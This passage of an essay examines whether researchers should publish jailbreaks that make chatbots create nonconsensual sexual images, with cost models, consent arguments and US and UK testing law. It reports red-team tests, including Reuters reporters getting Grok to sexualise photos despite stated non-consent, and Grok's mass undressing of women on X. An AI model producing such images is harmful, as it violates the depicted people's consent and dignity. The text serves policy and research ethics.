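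The report came out on 28 July, and WIRED covered it that day. Two days later, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked in a letter what, if anything, Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such pictures. Hugging Face could use the results to remove those Spaces, but abusers could use them to find the tools, so the list should go to the company and not to the public.

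Cui and colleagues, by contrast, withheld the name of a little-known archive of models that other sites had removed because, as far as they knew, no earlier research had documented it. Both decisions make sense. Hugging Face is well known, already prohibits this material and has a reputation to protect. The archive keeps what other sites delete, so naming it would probably attract more visitors without getting the models removed.

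Bouchaud and Semenzin also printed about a dozen of the explicit requests they had recorded. These requests describe what somebody wanted to see and give nobody a new ability. Any objection to printing them must rest on the distress they could cause or on respect for the people described.

### Whether small obstacles stop casual users

If people can find undressing tools with a simple search, the value of keeping a jailbreak out of the newspapers depends on how many would bother to search. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that 3.2 per cent of 7,231 adults surveyed in Australia, Britain and the United States said they had made, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent. The lead researcher, Rebecca Umbach, works for Google, according to her Google Research staff page.

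People who made the images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off. People who shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. Only 22 per cent of the makers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation, and 12 per cent did it for money. The usual targets were current or former sexual partners.

Some of the jokers would probably give up if a chatbot refused, since a joke is seldom worth much effort. Somebody set on ruining a former partner would probably keep looking for another way, and a person who enjoys experimenting may take a refusal as a challenge. People also have an obvious motive to describe abuse as a joke. The survey therefore gives some support to the idea that small obstacles help, but it doesn't show how many people they stop.

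The Grok case is more persuasive. In late December 2025, users of X began publicly asking the chatbot to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported on 22 January that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Undressing websites had existed for years, but it is hard to believe that most of these users would have gone looking for one if Grok had not been available on a site they already used.

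Other users could also see the requests and the results, so each picture was in effect a published example with its prompt attached. The episode is about as close as anyone has come to testing full publication on a large audience. But the tool was also easy to use and in the news, and nobody can separate those effects from the effect of publication. The episode still suggests that a working prompt in a news feed would reach many people who would never search for one, because they wouldn't need to know where to look or how to get past a refusal.

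Companies can restore some obstacles with little effort. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, reports that undressing apps were easy to find in Apple's and Google's app stores in March but no longer appeared in the same searches by June. Nobody has shown that fewer people made images as a result. But Flynn et al. (2025), who interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, also thought ease of access mattered. They recommended regulating the tools' availability, as well as searches and advertisements for them, instead of relying on criminal law alone.

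### A worked comparison

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how uplift and the speed of repair affect the choice of whether to publish. Suppose people use a jailbreak to make 200 abusive pictures a week, and a private report would lead the company to fix the weakness after 10 weeks. They would make 2,000 pictures in that time.

Suppose a researcher publishes everything, including the prompt. The embarrassed company repairs the flaw in three weeks, but the published prompt adds 500 pictures a week to the existing 200. The total is 2,100, slightly worse than with the private report. If the researcher instead publicises the failure without the prompt, and the company acts just as fast, the total is 600.

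More generally, suppose there are *b* abuses a week before publication, and publication adds *x* more a week. If the repair takes *T* weeks after a private report and *t* weeks after full publication, publication leads to less abuse when *t*(*b* + *x*) < *Tb*, or equivalently when *x* < *b*(*T*/*t* − 1). With these numbers, the two approaches lead to equal abuse when publication adds about 467 abuses a week.

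Publicity without the prompt would probably add some abuse too, by attracting attention. If it added 50 pictures a week, the total would be 750, still far below the other two. The total could also be lower than with full publication even if the repair took longer. If leaving out the prompt delayed the repair from three weeks to ten and added no abuse, the total would be 2,000, still slightly lower than with full publication.

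The result changes a lot if the repair doesn't hold. The table shows the number of abusive pictures over 26 weeks, assuming that the extra interest caused by publication doesn't fade.

| Choice | Repair works | Repair stops half the abuse | Repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | 2,000 | 3,600 | 5,200 |
| Full publication | 2,100 | 10,150 | 18,200 |
| Publicity without the prompt | 600 | 2,900 | 5,200 |

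When the repair stops only half the abuse, the break-even point for full publication falls from 467 extra pictures a week to about 48. If the repair fails, any extra abuse makes full publication worse. Interest would probably fade, which would make the totals for full publication too high. But Mindgard's experience suggests that partial repairs are common.

A repair after a private report might also take less than 10 weeks. If it took 22 days, the most that OpenAI's February repair could have taken, about 630 pictures would be made before the repair in this example, and full publication would be worse if it added more than about ten pictures a week. The break-even point would be much higher if the company ignored private reports, provided that publicity led it to make a repair that worked.

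The availability of other tools reduces the harm a jailbreak adds, but it probably doesn't change whether a private report or full publication is better. Suppose four-fifths of all these people would have used an undressing website if the chatbot had refused. The jailbreak is then responsible for only a fifth of the abuse, and the totals fall to 400 for a private report and 420 for full publication. Full publication is still worse. The order could change only if the people already using the jailbreak differed from those who learned of it through publication. They probably do differ, but in a way that makes full publication look worse, since somebody who copies a prompt from a news story is more likely to be a casual user who wouldn't have gone elsewhere.

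The most important number is *x*, the extra abuse that a published prompt causes, and none of the studies above measured it. Developers are best placed to measure it. A company that logs requests could count how often people tried a prompt, or a close variant, in the weeks before and after somebody published it.

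## Examples that depict real people or children

Counting how many people copy a published prompt doesn't account for the image the researcher made to demonstrate the jailbreak. Any harm from an image of an invented corpse comes when people see it. But a researcher who generates an image of a real woman undressed has made a sexual image of her before anyone decides whether to publish it, and she may object to that even if nobody else ever sees it.

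### Why making the picture needs consent

The argument from consent starts with a claim most people accept, that adults may decide for themselves whether anyone makes sexual images of them. A researcher who gets a chatbot to turn a stranger's photograph into a nude image makes that decision for the stranger. Good intentions do little to justify this, because the stranger didn't agree to the research either, and the image is the same one an abuser would have made.

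A fake sexualized picture can still hurt the person it depicts. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* reports that after people used Grok to undress the musician Julie Yukari in a photograph, she wanted to hide from everyone and felt ashamed of a body that wasn't hers. When she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit pictures.

Yukari's pictures were public, though, so her case is better evidence about circulating such pictures than about making them. Making a fake nude in private is a smaller wrong than publishing it, but it still exposes the woman to a risk she never accepted. Somebody could object that a researcher who makes the picture on a locked computer, looks at it once and deletes it has done little more than a man who imagines his neighbour naked, which may be creepy but doesn't harm her. The comparison has some force, but a picture can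 leak, unlike a daydream. A picture from a commercial chatbot may also remain on the company's computers, where the researcher can't delete it, and a stranger who finds it will see what looks like a photograph.

Legislators disagree about whether making such a picture should itself be a crime. In England and Wales, it became an offence in February 2026 to create, without the person's consent, a sexual image that appears to show a real adult, according to Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images*. The main US federal law on fake intimate images of adults covers only publishing them or threatening to do so.

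### Public figures and blurred pictures

Politicians and film stars accept that strangers will photograph and mock them, but not make pornography of them. Mindgard spared public figures publication by withholding its sexualised images of them, but it had still made the images.

Researchers have one good reason to test with famous people. A company may block only requests that name celebrities, and researchers can't check whether that filter works by using a photograph of an unknown tester. But they could ask a celebrity for permission. In January 2026 Włodzimierz Czarzasty, the speaker of Poland's parliament, said in a video that he would "almost want" Grok to undress him, to draw attention to the problem, as Fortune (2026) reported. His remark wasn't consent, and a researcher would need a clear agreement about what the picture would show and who would see it, but it suggests that some public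 figures might agree.

Blurring a picture before publication doesn't answer the objection to making it, and the researcher still has the unblurred version. Even if the published version hides a woman's face, friends may recognise her tattoo or the holiday photograph from her public profile that was used to make the picture. Hiding the face also prevents readers from checking that the model produced a recognisable person.

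### The Reuters test of Grok

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok on real people without undressing anyone who had refused, by using photographs of themselves and one another. X had announced new limits in January 2026 on the images Grok could post publicly, and the reporters, six men and three women in Britain and the United States, then checked what the chatbot would still do in private. They uploaded clothed photographs and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, telling Grok in invented scenarios that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't agreed. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

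The full story, republished as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade them. Later in January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent might mean that xAI had changed something, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical requests that Reuters tried, so a chatbot could evidently refuse them.

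The design works because the refusals of consent were fictional. The reporters could find out what Grok does when a user says that a woman hasn't consented, without subjecting anyone to it against her will. The story also describes some of the results in words and gives the counts, so readers can understand the failure without seeing a colleague in a bikini.

They didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which might have broken US law, so nobody can say from this test whether Grok would have gone further. The story also doesn't compare requests that included warnings with requests that didn't, so the warnings may have made Grok somewhat more cautious even though they failed to stop it most of the time.

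Using colleagues' photographs also raises a problem of consent. A junior reporter whose editor asks for a picture may find it hard to say no. People can also misjudge how they will feel. The South Korean students, for example, were upset by insults they had deliberately provoked. An organisation copying this method should let people decline without giving a reason and withdraw their pictures after seeing the results, although it can't promise to get the pictures back from the AI company.

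### Whether proof can outweigh a refusal

A fake nude made from a woman's photograph proves that a model will produce such images, but one made from a willing tester's photograph proves it equally well. The public's interest in proof can therefore hardly ever outweigh a woman's refusal. Newspapers sometimes print pictures that the people in them would rather keep private, such as photographs of guards abusing prisoners. The usual defence is that the picture records something that happened and that no other picture would prove it. That defence doesn't cover a fake nude, which records nothing about the woman it shows.

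One exception might be a model trained on one person's face, since only a picture of that person would fully prove what the model does. But a researcher could tell the person about the model and let them decide whether to allow such a picture. If they refused, the researcher could still describe how the model's maker advertised it, which doesn't require running the model.

Another case might be a picture that an abuser has already made. Giving it to the police may help the victim, and waiting for her permission could delay that help. Even then, it is hard to think of a reason the general public would need to see it. If the company denied that its model had produced the picture, the victim could show the evidence to a journalist she trusted, who could report on it.

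### What the Take It Down Act allows

The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish online a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult, meaning a computer-made intimate picture that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. Four further conditions apply:

- The person didn't consent to publication.
- The person hadn't voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.
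- What the picture shows isn't a matter of public concern.
- The publisher either meant to cause harm or did cause it, including psychological or reputational harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the pictures show a minor. The offence involving minors requires an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody.

A researcher who posts a fake nude of an actress to prove that a jailbreak works could therefore commit the offence without wishing her harm. The broken safeguard is a matter of public concern, as the researcher might argue, but the condition refers to what the picture depicts, which is her body.

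The exceptions give researchers more room, covering disclosures made "reasonably and in good faith" to the police, in legal proceedings, or for "a legitimate medical, scientific, or education purpose". A researcher who shows one picture to a peer reviewer has a much better claim to this protection than one who posts it on X, where most viewers have no scientific purpose. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, argues that the language is ambiguous and that the few exceptions don't go far enough. This is a reason to give researchers clearer guidance on what they may do, and for them to be careful until they have it.

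The Take It Down Act also exempts people who publish intimate pictures of themselves. A tester who used a colleague's photograph would need the colleague's permission both to make the picture and to publish it, because consent to the first doesn't establish consent to the second. Pictures of people in bikinis probably fall outside the law, and nudes with the intimate parts covered may too, since the law's definition of an intimate picture concerns nudity and sexual conduct. The person shown could still have good reason to object to either kind of picture.

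Platforms must remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The removal rules don't include the exception for science that applies to posting, so a platform could have to remove a picture that a researcher posted lawfully.

### Why US researchers can't make images of children

Consent can't solve the problem when the picture shows a child, because children can't consent. The Take It Down Act leaves child sexual abuse material to older and stricter laws. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wrote in The New York Times' *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem* that producing or possessing such material is a serious crime, with no exception for research or testing.

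*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that the federal government has authorised only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) to handle such material. This also rules out a restricted archive or a private showing to reviewers.

The law is less settled for children who don't exist. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children. Congress responded with a statute that covers computer-made images if they are legally obscene, as Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains. The legality of some invented images can still be argued in court, but testers can't rely on this because they can't know beforehand whether a model will produce an obscene picture or one that resembles a real child.

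Arkansas exempts good-faith adversarial testing from its own law against AI-made abuse images. A tester there could still face federal charges.

### Authorised testing in Britain

Britain's ban on these images also kept developers from testing their safeguards directly, which is the UK government's main reason for changing the law.

Sections 111 and 112 of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June. They let the Secretary of State make regulations that protect people whom the minister has authorised to test whether a technology can create prohibited material, but they don't provide a defence by themselves. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and make it a crime to break the conditions. The protection can cover images of children, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent.

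The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test AI models. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that the government also planned a group of experts to oversee the testing, prevent leaks and support the testers. These measures would not protect a freelance researcher who tests a model at home without authorisation, even if the research is good.

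Another part of the Act affects prompts and methods. Britain already bans so-called paedophile manuals, but the ban excludes advice on making AI-generated images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. Section 75 would extend the ban to such advice, though the official text lists the section as not yet in force. Once it is, just having a working jailbreak for such images could be a crime for anyone without a legitimate reason. The common compromise of describing the method but withholding the picture would therefore carry legal risk.

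### Producing an illegal image by accident

A tester may come across a sexual image of a real person or a child without looking for one. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that more work on its jailbreak would probably turn up material that would "trigger police at your door". Mindgard was right to stop without checking whether he was correct.

Anyone who produces an illegal image should stop the test at once. They shouldn't save, copy or screenshot the image, or send it to a colleague, a journalist or the AI company, because each new copy may be another offence. They also shouldn't repeat the prompt to check whether the result was a fluke, because a second image would not be an accident.

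The tester should write down the time, the product and what happened, in words only, and report it promptly. The report can go to the police, or to NCMEC's CyberTipline in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The tester should also tell the developer, but only after a lawyer has advised on how to describe the problem without sending anything illegal.

Legal advice is urgent if the device has already saved the picture. US federal law provides a narrow defence for someone who possessed fewer than three such images and let nobody but the police see them. The person must also have promptly and in good faith either taken reasonable steps to destroy the images or reported them and given the police access. The defence covers possession but not production, so it doesn't permit testing.

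A tester could also lose an account. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, plans to require platforms to ban users who generate child sexual abuse material, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. The requirement would take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves it. Reporting the material promptly would at least support an appeal.

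### The failures that outsiders can't prove

Outsiders can usually publish proof that a chatbot writes erotica or draws fictional corpses, but they can't lawfully prove that it will draw the sexual abuse of a child, which is far worse. If nobody has published such an example for a particular model, that is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

Companies also have trouble testing their models for child sexual exploitation. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, promised in 2024 to follow child-safety principles that include red-teaming, but Mithani reports that few discuss this work publicly, perhaps because they fear legal trouble. Anthropic said its own experts test for such exploitation. Thorn, a charity that builds child-protection technology, has to wait for feedback from partners who can legally view the material, and one of its engineers said it would do more testing if the legal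 risks were clearer. Harmless substitutes, such as a child wearing glasses, can't test a filter that catches only the illegal combination.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for companies that test their models. The Justice Department could act sooner by promising not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. She acknowledges that careless testers might leak what they make and that abusers might claim to be testers. Some politicians also don't want to be seen giving technology companies more immunity.

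Pfefferkorn suggested protecting only a company's employees and contractors, to keep abusers from claiming the protection. That would probably help companies find and fix more failures, but outsiders would still need a company's permission to look for the worst ones, so they couldn't check its claims independently.

Other US proposals leave much the same gap. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes that states create a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work, but states can't waive federal law. A Senate bill described in Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would limit civil liability for companies that screen their training data, but it wouldn't cover testing what a finished model produces. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill on chatbots and children, defines a "qualified researcher" as someone with relevant expertise and a public-interest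 purpose that satisfies the Federal Trade Commission. This definition could help choose independent testers, but it alone doesn't allow anyone to make illegal images.

Congress has considered narrow immunity for handling child sexual abuse material before. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) records that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect approved companies that store it for the police. But storing evidence of an existing crime is easier to defend than making new images, especially as a model may produce a real child's face. Authorised testing is justified only if testers make as few images as possible, destroy them afterwards under supervision, and can't answer their question with harmless substitutes.

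Britain could give the public some of the missing evidence without letting more people see the images. The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation, so ministers could require testers to publish results for each product, including how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Ministers could also ensure that some testers don't work for the companies whose models they test.
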